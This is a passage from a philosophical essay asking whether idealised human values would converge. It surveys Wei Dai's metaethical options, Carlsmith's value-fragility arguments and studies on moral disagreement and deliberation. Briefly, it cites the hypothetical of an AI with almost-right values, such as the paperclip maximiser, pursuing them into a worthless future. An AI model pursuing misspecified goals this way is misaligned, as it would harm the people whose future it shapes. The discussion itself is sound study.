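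Culture changes much faster than genes. When a reader asked whether the principle also covers ideas, Yudkowsky said it doesn't, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. The genetic argument therefore gives no reason to expect people to have the same religion, code of honour or view of animals, and these are among the attitudes that idealisation starts from.

### From shared machinery to shared values

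Humans all have the ability to learn a language, but they speak thousands of different ones because each child's brain responds to the speech around it. A child learns Finnish in one place and Hopi in another. The capacity for moral feeling may work similarly, with upbringing determining what disgusts a person.

The argument that shared human nature would lead idealised people to the same values assumes that idealisation removes the differences added by culture and temperament. More information will not always remove them, as Brandt found in the case of the Hopi children's birds. Growing up further together might do more. But if everyone came to agree because the procedure had placed them all in one long conversation, that conversation would explain much of the agreement, and a different one might have led them to different values.

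Another reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post guessed that he was preparing to argue for a more or less objective morality for humans, and raised a doubt about any such argument. The reader reasoned that what all humans share can't settle a dispute between two of them, because both already have it, and that no human could hold a moral view that really was contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky replied that the post was not groundwork for that argument. The reader's point is a good one about present views but less decisive about idealised views, since a person can hold an opinion now that her own emotions would lead her to give up later.

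### Wei Dai's six possibilities

Wei Dai (2014), in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, distinguished six views about value that are easy to confuse. He thought all six were plausible and did not choose between them. The table gives his labels and adds what each view implies about procedures and answers.

| Dai's label | What would be true | One correct procedure? | One answer for everyone? |
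|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Realist and internalist | There are facts about what to value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences. | Not implied, since several procedures might find the same facts | Yes, for most intelligent beings |
| 2. Realist and externalist | Such facts exist and move most intelligent beings, but only partly control what they do. | Not implied | In part: they share moral values but keep others of their own |
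| 3. Relativist | There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences. | Yes | Not implied |
| 4. Subjectivist | There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads her to one result. | No | Not implied, though each person has her own answer |
| 5. Moral anti-realist | Reflection can lead the same person to different results. | No | No |
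| 6. Normative anti-realist | There are not even facts about what is rational. | No | No |

Under possibility 5, reflection doesn't lead a person to one determinate set of values. In Dai's example, someone's final values might depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she began to reflect, or on the order in which she encountered the arguments. This possibility especially worried a reader who returned to the list in 2025.

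The difference between 3 and 4 is subtler. In both, Ruth may reflect until her values settle. In 3, she could reflect in the wrong way, and Dai says she might then end up with values that are wrong for her. In 4, there is no standard by which her way of reflecting could be wrong.

Dai placed Yudkowsky at 3 or maybe 4, and Yudkowsky agreed in a comment that this was right if he used Dai's terms. Dai could not tell whether Yudkowsky believed there are facts about how every kind of mind should form its preferences. In his own terms, Yudkowsky sounds more like a realist. Dai reports him as saying that there are moral facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be moved by them.

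Neither 3 nor 4 implies that humans would agree. A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky accepts 3 for minds in general but separately claims that human preferences, once consistent, would overlap substantially. For humans alone, 2 would then be true as well. Dai accepted this reading of Yudkowsky. The extra claim is about human psychology, so it could be false even if the rest of Yudkowsky's view were true.

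### Agreement at a high level of abstraction

People's values may have more in common when described in general terms. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* imagines one person who loves pizza and hates that seafood exists, and another who loves seafood and hates that pizza exists. No world would be perfect for both, but both want tasty food and could be happy enough in a world where people eat what they like and can avoid what they hate. The essay hypothesises that most human values converge in a similar way at a very high level of generality, perhaps on human flourishing.

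The essay supports this with a counting argument. An abstract description leaves out detail, so many concrete preferences correspond to the same abstract one. In the discussion below the essay, a defender sets out a model in which the world can be in one of six states, a to f. States a, b and c count as x, and d, e and f count as y. One person ranks the x states a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them c, b, a, but both think that d, e and f are far worse. They disagree about which state is best but agree that x is better than y.

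The critic in this exchange replied that people have to act in the concrete world. Two people who agree on x still have to choose between a, b and c, and they can either compromise on b or fight.

Part of the agreement comes from having fewer options to rank. Six states can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, but x and y in only two, so two people ranking at random would agree on the full ranking one time in 720 and on the abstract one half the time. With only one category left, they would always agree, in the thin sense that Sobel warned about. Here, though, agreeing on x rules out d, e and f, which might be disasters.

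*How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* also considers what to do if people's abstract values differ. It favours multiplying people's scores for each possible world over adding them, so that one person with enormous desires can't outweigh everybody else. Suppose Ruth and Colin score world G at 90 and 1, and world H at 10 and 10. G wins by 91 to 20 if the scores are added, but H wins by 100 to 90 if they are multiplied. Either rule may give a fair compromise, but that wouldn't show that Ruth and Colin value the same thing.

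People's preferences about how to reflect further complicate the argument. Someone who enjoys the thrill of stealing but wants to be good may prefer to delete the desire to steal rather than balance it against the desire to be good. The essay concedes that simulating the person's whole mind might be the only way to predict such choices. The result could then depend on the path the reflection takes.

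### Small differences pursued to the extreme

People whose values agree in everyday life may still favour very different worlds. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) applied one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to human beings. Yudkowsky worried that an AI with almost the right values would create a worthless future if it pursued them with enough power. The standard example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith asked: if slight differences in values are so dangerous, why aren't the differences between people dangerous too?

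The argument relies on what writers on AI call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law about measures that fail once they become targets. Two standards may pick out the same options in familiar cases, but across a much larger range, the option that scores highest on one may score terribly on the other. Carlsmith's clearest human example contrasts classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The figures in the table are invented.

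| World | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 100 | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| After curing a disease | 110 | 30 | 80 | −30 |
| Galaxies full of bliss, with some suffering | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | −1,000 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two utilitarians may both want to cure a disease, but with unlimited power, one would fill the galaxies with life and the other would remove all life from them, even if they have read the same books and have the same friends. Agreement about ordinary cases is therefore poor evidence that two people value the same thing.

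People also disagree about Yudkowsky's own examples of ruined futures. He thought a future would lose its value if people repeated one perfect experience for ever, or lived in machines that cut them off from reality. Carlsmith has friends who would accept such futures. They might change their minds on reflection, but he calls the idea that humans would robustly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also points out that many desires are partial, and people who each want good things for themselves agree only in the *de se* sense. In his later essay *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he uses "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

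Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight. Katja Grace had objected that the usual examples remove one whole component of value, like the nose from a face. A computer that learns to draw faces makes errors, but it almost never leaves out the nose. Carlsmith also thinks that a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from the idea of anybody having unlimited power. His argument is a bigger problem for the one-answer claim than for everyday cooperation, because the claim concerns what people would value in every case, including cases that none of them will face.

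Readers of the essay disagreed about whether Yudkowsky was committed to human convergence. Some pointed out that the 2004 proposal allows for failure. Another quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky says that a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with other people if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them. Yudkowsky granted that some psychopaths might refuse the pill, and even one such refusal would refute the one-answer claim for humanity as a whole. Two years after the essay appeared, one reader still valued it for plainly stating the uncomfortable conclusion that, if only one's own exact values are safe, we should fear other people with power about as much as we fear the paperclip machine.

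Some replies to Carlsmith try to avoid that conclusion. One suggests that people's theories diverge more than their instincts do, so someone who gained great power would revise their theory if it recommended something monstrous. Another points out that people who each want food only for themselves can all support a plan to feed everyone, so their wishes need to be included but don't need to be the same.

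Another reply is that people's values refer to one another. If Ruth wants Colin to get what he wants, her ideal world can't be terrible for him. How much this helps them agree depends on how much she cares. Suppose one world is worth 100 to Ruth and nothing to Colin, while another is worth 70 to each of them. If she counts Colin's benefit at w times her own, she prefers the second world only when 70 + 70w exceeds 100, so w must be above about 0.43. The reader who made this reply thought it plausible that such concern would survive reflection, but only "if you pick the right human".

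## What studies of disagreement and deliberation show, 1993–2026

Whether a person's concern for others would survive reflection depends on what human beings are like, which psychologists and anthropologists have studied for decades. But they have never observed an idealised person, who would know every relevant fact, imagine every life vividly and have unlimited time to think. So no survey can directly confirm or refute the claim that everyone, once idealised, would agree about what to value.

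Present disagreement is therefore weak evidence by itself that idealised people would disagree. It matters more whether disagreement shrinks as people learn more, become more consistent and reflect for longer. Suppose two countries are 40 points apart on both euthanasia and whether parents may hit their children. If the best-informed people in the two countries are only 10 points apart on hitting children but still 40 points apart on euthanasia, idealisation looks more likely to settle the dispute about hitting children. This is still an extrapolation, since a gap that shrinks over a weekend of discussion might widen again after a year of it.

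### Looking for an excuse

Philosophers who expect idealised people to agree usually attribute existing disagreements to something that idealisation would remove, such as factual error, self-interest or faulty reasoning. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call these *defusing explanations*, and in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008) they tested them on well-documented moral disagreements. When no defusing explanation could account for a disagreement, they concluded that it would probably survive idealisation. Brandt had looked for differences in factual belief behind the Hopi treatment of birds, but Doris and Plakias could also draw on experiments.

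*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) describes one of their cases, which used unpublished data from a study of Chinese students and American students of European descent. The students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish somebody at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right. Both groups gave much the same answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain. The town was imaginary, so the students had nothing to gain from their answers.

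None of the usual ways of explaining the disagreement away seems to fit, but Fitzpatrick points out how much the two groups share. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which suggests that they minded what happened to him. Both groups apparently value individual liberty and peace in the community, but differ over how much of one to give up for the other. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people would agree about what is valuable. However, these shared values don't settle what the authorities should do, and the students already agreed about the facts they were asked about.

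Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias had found a similar disagreement in "Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?" (1993). They told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a bathroom with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of custom or personal choice. Most other people, especially poorer ones, condemned them, and their emotional reactions predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. Education may have freed the students from a prejudice, in which case it might free everyone else too. Or the students may simply have learned the attitudes of another group, since they had spent years among people who thought as they did.

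Doris and Plakias's test requires a list of the defects that idealisation would remove, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised March 2026) gives emotion as an example. Many philosophers think emotion distorts judgment, while others think it helps people notice what matters. The entry suggests that confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive in ideal conditions may be premature while such questions remain open.

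### Insults in the American South

Doris and Plakias relied most heavily on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued that white southerners in the United States have a *culture of honour*, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary, or lose his reputation for strength. Nisbett and Cohen trace this culture to herding. Herds are much easier to steal than land, so where the law could not protect them, herdsmen deterred thieves by being known to retaliate. Many settlers of the South came from herding regions of Britain, and the attitude persisted after the herding ended.

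In one field experiment, researchers sent employers across the United States a letter from a fictional job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers analysed 112 replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. Southern employers responded more sympathetically to the killer than northern ones did, but the two groups treated the car thief alike. Nisbett and Cohen, in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, found that western companies were also more understanding about the killing than northern ones.

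Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), studied the question in the laboratory. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. A man working for the experimenters bumped into some of the students as they walked down a narrow corridor and swore at them. Students in the control groups walked down the corridor undisturbed.

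The first experiment had 83 participants, who afterwards finished a story in which a man named Larry tries to kiss another man's fiancée. The second had 173 participants, who gave saliva samples before and after the insult. The researchers tested the samples for cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance.

| | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
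|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The insult did not make southerners hostile in general. They were no more likely than anyone else to see anger in photographs of faces or to complete a string of letters as "fight" instead of "light". In the first experiment, observers thought that 65% of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, compared with 15% of the southerners, but later experiments did not clearly replicate this result. Because the students came from prosperous families and the southerners had chosen to study in the North, Cohen and colleagues suspect that a more typical sample would have shown larger differences.

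Doris and his co-authors argue in the encyclopedia that the usual ways of explaining away disagreement don't account for the contrast. Northerners and southerners agree that the man in the corridor delivered an insult. A southern employer gains nothing by sympathising with a stranger from Michigan, and there is no evidence that southerners reason worse than other people. If two groups with the same language and similar ways of life differ so deeply, groups with less in common can hardly be expected to agree.

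The laboratory results are vivid but support this argument less than they seem to. A rise in testosterone is not a moral judgement, and a man who has just been insulted is in the state that Firth's requirement of dispassion was meant to exclude. The letters are better evidence, because the employers wrote them calmly about somebody else's quarrel. Surveys also help. White southern men were no more likely than others to approve of violence in general, but they were more willing to say that a man may kill to defend his house.

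Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) object that northerners and southerners may both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly. If so, they disagree about degree, which still matters when somebody is sentencing or hiring a person who has been violent. Their disagreement may also hide a difference over facts. A herdsman who retaliates because nobody else will protect him may only want to be safe, as a northern farmer does. If his descendants still retaliate partly for safety, they might stop on learning that retaliation makes them less safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts this possibility but adds that southerners might tolerate the extra violence for the sake of honour. The experiments do not show which they would do, because nobody gave the participants the facts and asked them again.

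Fitzpatrick's broader objection draws on much psychological research suggesting that most moral judgements are quick, automatic reactions that owe little to conscious reasoning. For instance, some people immediately condemn consensual incest between siblings but cannot name a principle that explains why. The employers and students in these studies had probably never tried to bring their reactions into reflective equilibrium. Someone who expects reflection to produce agreement can therefore accept that people disagree beforehand. The objection weakens the case against agreement but doesn't provide evidence for it. In the simulations described earlier, agents often still disagreed after reaching equilibrium.

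### What sixty societies praise

The strongest evidence of common ground comes from Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), in "Is It Good to Cooperate?" They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and picked out seven kinds of behaviour that such solutions involve:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
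- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

They then searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for passages that describe any of these as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone.

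This near-unanimity is hard to reconcile with the view that moralities vary without limit. If societies praised and condemned these behaviours at random, about half of the judgements would have been unfavourable. The finding also fits the argument from shared human nature, since people everywhere have had relatives to care for and neighbours to trade with. But the researchers looked only for behaviour that their theory predicted people would praise, so the finding does not cover sex, religion or the treatment of animals.

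A list of good things also doesn't show which comes first. Ruth and Colin could both praise all seven and still disagree about whether to hire a lazy cousin or a hard-working stranger, since each would be praising something on the list. A society that always puts family first and one that always puts fairness first would look the same in this study. Two groups could also agree that loyalty is good and go to war because of it, since helping one's own group can mean harming another.

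A shared way of judging can cause disagreement. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* describes research in five small-scale societies and two large ones. People generally condemned a wrong more severely when it was recent and local than when it had happened far away or long ago, and what authority figures said about the wrong also affected their judgements. If everybody follows this pattern, people in different places will condemn different acts. Idealisation might remove the bias towards what is near, as Firth's disinterest was supposed to. But if each person values special concern for her own community, coherence gives her no reason to give it up.

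### Accidents and intentions

In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked whether people everywhere distinguish a man who deliberately poisons a well from one who thinks the powder is harmless, as most Europeans and North Americans would. They studied eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and two Western ones, one of them in Los Angeles. Participants judged stories about theft, violence, a poisoned well and forbidden food. In some versions the person acted on purpose, and in others he made a mistake.

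People in Los Angeles almost completely excused a man who had acted on a reasonable mistake. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some they judged a man who poisoned by mistake to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who did so deliberately. The stories supplied the facts, so ignorance of what had happened can't easily explain the difference. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western pattern may be a fairly recent cultural development rather than part of human nature.

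Barrett himself later read the results more cautiously. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), he and Saxe argue that no known society ignores people's reasons altogether. Every society in the 2016 study treated some reasons, including self-defence and necessity, as an excuse for hitting someone. Whether a society excused mistakes also depended heavily on the kind of act. Differences in how societies judged the particular scenarios explained about twice as much of the variation as differences in the weight they gave to intention.

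Barrett and Saxe also describe an experiment that comes closer to measuring the effect of reflection. Researchers compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The islanders, who have a norm against speculating about what other people are thinking, judged accidental harm more harshly than the other groups did. But a prompt to focus on a character's thoughts influenced the islanders' judgements the most. They may not usually attend to thoughts when they judge an action, and considering the facts more fully could reduce this sort of difference between groups.

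In other cases, people may be answering different questions. In many societies, if someone causes a death, even by accident, their family must compensate the victim's family. That rule decides who bears the loss, and people can accept it while agreeing that an accident is less wicked than a murder. Similarly, Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that their informants in Madagascar believed incest brings catastrophe on a whole community even if the couple did not know they were related, so intention seemed irrelevant. Yet the same people understood why intention matters when somebody breaks a neighbour's bucket. The belief about catastrophe is a factual one, and better information might change it.

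Other differences are harder to explain away. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found that rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas judge causing harm to be no worse than failing to prevent it, while urban Maya nearby and Western internet users judge it to be substantially worse. Doris and his co-authors regard this as a compelling example of a systematic difference. Philosophers who have spent their careers reflecting on the question disagree in the same way. Utilitarians agree with the rural Maya, while many other philosophers agree with the urban Maya.

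### Forty years of values in 76 countries

Schooling, television and the internet have spread across much of the world since 1980, which should have brought people's values closer together if information alone could do so. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, looked for such an effect in the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions about values, and calculated how widely the national averages were spread for each question in each wave.

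The spread increased for 27 of the 40 values. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% for euthanasia. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The divergence also appeared among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, so the addition of more varied countries does not fully explain it.

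These figures count against the idea that contact and development automatically make people agree. They are weaker evidence about idealised people, because the survey recorded people's opinions but not how they reached them, and a country's values can also change through propaganda or fear. The seven values that diverged most did so mainly in the first five waves, after which the divergence levelled off. Countries in the same region grew more alike, perhaps because people influence each other's values, or perhaps only because neighbours went through the same events.

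Countries might also be heading towards the same values at different speeds. *Cultures and Persons* cites an analysis which found that support for personal freedom and choice was rising in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. In an invented example, two countries start at 0.4 on some scale and move towards 0.9, the first covering 30% of the remaining distance every decade and the second 5%. The gap between them widens for about sixty years and then slowly closes, so forty years of divergence would be consistent with eventual agreement. The Pakistani answers about obedience don't fit this explanation, since they moved in the opposite direction from the Australian ones. Jackson and Medvedev also found that average support for the values that diverged most had been stable across Africa and Asia.

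### Philosophers as a test case

Moral philosophers have examined the arguments and know each other's objections, so they are probably closer to ideal conditions than anyone else who answers surveys. Brian Leiter therefore thinks their disagreements are the best evidence against agreement in general.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020 and reported the results in "Philosophers on Philosophy" (2023). No ethical theory came close to a majority, even though respondents could accept or lean towards more than one. About 32% favoured deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have better consequences. About 31% favoured consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

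The respondents agreed more about particular cases. Asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, 63% said they would divert it and 13% said they would not. If the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a bridge into its path, 56% would not push him and 22% would. People who disagree about why an act is wrong may therefore still agree that it is. Even so, more than a fifth of the respondents would push the man when most of their colleagues would not, and this difference can't be entirely due to people never having thought about the question.

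One can still reply, as Parfit did, that secular ethics is a young subject. Philosophers also choose their specialities, their teachers and the journals they read, so their views may reflect those of the people around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement notes that it is hard to tell whether any particular philosopher has reflected competently, because nobody has said precisely what competent reflection requires.

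Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found a more basic problem with determinacy, because people's moral judgments depended partly on the order in which they read the cases. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), they gave pairs of moral cases to several hundred professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. People who read about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley before they read about diverting the trolley were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups, and it even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

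In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by telling some participants to take their time and consider different versions of each case before answering. The effect was no smaller among these participants, or among those who were familiar with the cases, claimed expertise on them, or reported a stable opinion beforehand. The result is direct evidence of path dependence in people trained to reflect. But the delay was brief, and a single answer to an online questionnaire doesn't show what someone would conclude after longer reflection. The philosophers never saw that the order had affected them, and many would presumably have reconsidered if they had. Whether they would then have settled on the same answer is unknown.

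### When people deliberate together

Experiments in which people discuss a question come closer to testing reflection, because researchers can compare participants' views before and after. James Fishkin designed the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated small groups and questions experts. In September 2019, he and his colleagues held one called "America in One Room", which brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group answered the same questions without meeting.

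The parties moved closer on many of the issues that had divided them most. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from roughly 80% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 hourly minimum wage fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Participants also came to like their opponents more. These changes took only one weekend, so much of what looks like a clash of values must rest on ignorance, suspicion or never having met the other side.

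But most of the questions were about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy because they learn about its effects. A Democrat who decides that a higher minimum wage would close small businesses may care about the poor as much as before. The experiment therefore shows that deliberation removes disagreements of the kind nearly everyone expected it to remove, but it gives less evidence about those that remain once people agree on the facts.

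In a 2013 study of several deliberative polls, Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean found that deliberation brought participants closer to agreeing about what the choice was, but did not generally increase agreement on the answers. If people ranking three levels of tax all treat the question as one of more or less, for example, those who prefer the highest level and those who prefer the lowest will both rank the middle one second. Seeing the options in the same order, from low to high, makes it easier to find a majority but leaves people with different aims.

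The outcome of a discussion also depends on who takes part. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. People from liberal Boulder talked only to each other, as did people from conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Each group became more united, and the two cities moved further apart. The groups lacked the balanced briefings and mixed membership of a deliberative poll, so the result doesn't refute Fishkin's. But it shows that only having people talk things over can produce either outcome.

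"AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes experiments with an AI mediator and 5,734 participants in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The participants criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their positions often moved closer together. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

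The people who reached this agreement began with different opinions, and the final statements gave real weight to dissenters' criticisms. But the system searched for wording that people would endorse, which may favour the thin kind of agreement Sobel warned about. Because the mediator proposed the common ground, another mediator might have led the same group to a different statement that they accepted just as readily.

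All these discussions lasted hours or days. University courses allow somewhat slower reflection, and Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer used them for a controlled study published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article and spent 50 minutes discussing it. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus receipts showed that the share of larger food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed the same among the others.

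So moral argument can change what people think and even what they eat. But the article argued for only one side, and students who had read a good defence of eating meat might have moved the other way. More than half of the group did not accept the conclusion after hearing the case for it. To learn whether they would end up agreeing, researchers would have to give different people the arguments on both sides, in different orders, and follow them for years.

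### Psychopathy and "every human mind"

Even if ordinary people converged, a claim about every human being would also have to cover people who seem to lack ordinary concern for others, such as psychopaths. Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes shallow emotion, lack of remorse and a readiness to use people. Psychologists usually measure it by degree, and common estimates suggest that about one adult in a hundred is markedly psychopathic. Psychopaths are the closest real-life examples of the coherent eccentric, though many are too impulsive to be very coherent.

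Most children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. For some years, psychologists thought that psychopaths could not draw this distinction between conventional and moral rules. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others and found that the psychopaths did not draw it properly. They treated every rule as moral, perhaps because they wanted to impress him, although he had expected them to treat every rule as a convention.

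Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many of the acts most people consider wrong whatever the rules say, and asked them to pick those out. Prisoners with high overall scores for psychopathy did about as well as the rest. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Hauser had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in "Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care".

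If that is right, more information won't make psychopaths agree with other people, because they already know what other people think and why. One could reply that they know it only as a colour-blind person knows that grass is green. Perhaps a psychopath who fully imagined his victim's fear would care about it. A brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) offers some support. In the study, 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men watched films of one hand hurting or caressing another. Brain regions involved in being touched in these ways oneself responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. The offenders apparently had some capacity for empathy that they did not ordinarily use.

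A procedure that requires vivid imagination would make psychopaths use their capacity for empathy. But a pattern of brain activity is not the same as wanting to help, and a psychopath who can turn his empathy on may also be able to turn it off once he has learned what he wanted to know. Under a procedure like Yudkowsky's, the result would depend on whether he wishes he cared, and Yudkowsky granted that some psychopaths might refuse a pill that made them care.

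## Who decides which procedure is correct, 2005–2026

What a psychopath should value may depend on how we idealise him, so someone has to decide which procedure is correct. The one-procedure claim is that exactly one procedure is correct. On the constitutive view, something other than accuracy must make that procedure correct.

### Enoch's watch

Enoch pressed this difficulty in "Why Idealize?" (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has reason to keep his watch charged and clean, because there is a correct time and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, the watch would be right even with a dying battery, and he would have no reason to maintain it. Enoch thinks that holders of the constitutive view treat a person's desires as making things valuable in the same way, but idealise those desires anyway.

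Defenders of idealisation could reply that informed desires give more believable results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that philosophers could construct many theories with the same results, so a theory needs other support. Lewis appealed to our ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it is worth having. Enoch answers that we do this because we assume there is a truth to find, so the practice better fits the view that idealising helps us track that truth.

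He did make the large concession that his objection does not defeat philosophers who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that Lewis, Brandt and Railton had all presented their theories as revisions of that idea.

Sobel's ice-cream test, described earlier, rests on an argument about the object of a desire. If Ruth longs to be a surgeon but pictures a job without blood or night shifts, she wants something that doesn't exist. That is a reason to prefer her informed desire without assuming that surgery is good for her.

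Sobel also denies that a subjectivist (someone who thinks a person's attitudes determine what is valuable for her) must start from actual desires and justify any departure from them. Enoch had argued that only actual desires keep a person's good from seeming alien to her. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and hardly anybody feels alienated by a recommendation he would not have thought of. He adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig a theory would be foolish to choose full information, because it is so hard to predict what a fully informed person would want. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

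I find Sobel's argument convincing, but it justifies only as much idealisation as a person needs to see what her options are like. It does not determine which of two well-informed desires should take priority when they conflict. Defenders of idealisation also disagree about how much information that requires, as the difference between Lewis and Railton showed. Sobel accepts that a procedure loses this justification to the extent that it can't forecast perfectly, and his earlier objections suggested that no procedure can.

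### Whether the facts can choose

Carlsmith examines the problem at length in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). He begins with a robot that maximises paperclips. If its goal is written in one place in its program, engineers can read it, so they don't need to idealise the robot to find out what it values. They can also give the robot more knowledge and then check that the goal is unchanged. Human values apparently aren't stored in one place like this. People's desires, principles and habits are tangled together, and idealisation has to produce a coherent set of values from them. On the constitutive view, nobody can check whether the procedure has preserved a person's true values, because her true values are whatever values the procedure gives her.

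Suppose a novel turns most altruistic readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or mistakes in logic. Ruth, an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. Today she would call the book brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. Which description is right depends on whether the correct procedure includes reading the book. Carlsmith considers three things that might settle this: the facts alone, Ruth's current attitudes, and the attitudes she would have if she were idealised.

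An appeal to the facts alone leads naturally to full information. Once Ruth knows everything, no discovery could show that she should have waited. However, a being that knew everything would need a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build intricate machines of light for reasons no human could follow. This being tells him that it would be a dreadful mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has understood something or gone mad. Similarly, few people would let an ant whose mind had been enlarged until it knew everything decide what is good for ants. He admits that this is more an uneasy feeling than a precise objection.

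The bigger problem is that full information leaves conflicts between commitments unresolved. Colin knew every relevant fact about suits and drowning children, and he still had to give up one of his three claims. Carlsmith argues that if some knowledge of the world can't settle which of Colin's commitments matters most, complete knowledge won't either.

One suggestion is to borrow standards from subjects where we can check our answers. If scientists do well by preferring simple theories, perhaps people should prefer simple moral principles. But simplicity is useful in science because simple theories often turn out to be true, and on the constitutive view there is no moral truth yet for simple principles to match. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about adding empathy or calm to the procedure, since the facts don't show why calm judgments should count for more than heated ones.

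### Letting each person choose

A subjectivist may say that the correct procedure for Ruth is the one she favours. Yudkowsky's proposal partly took this approach, by making people more like the people they wished to be.

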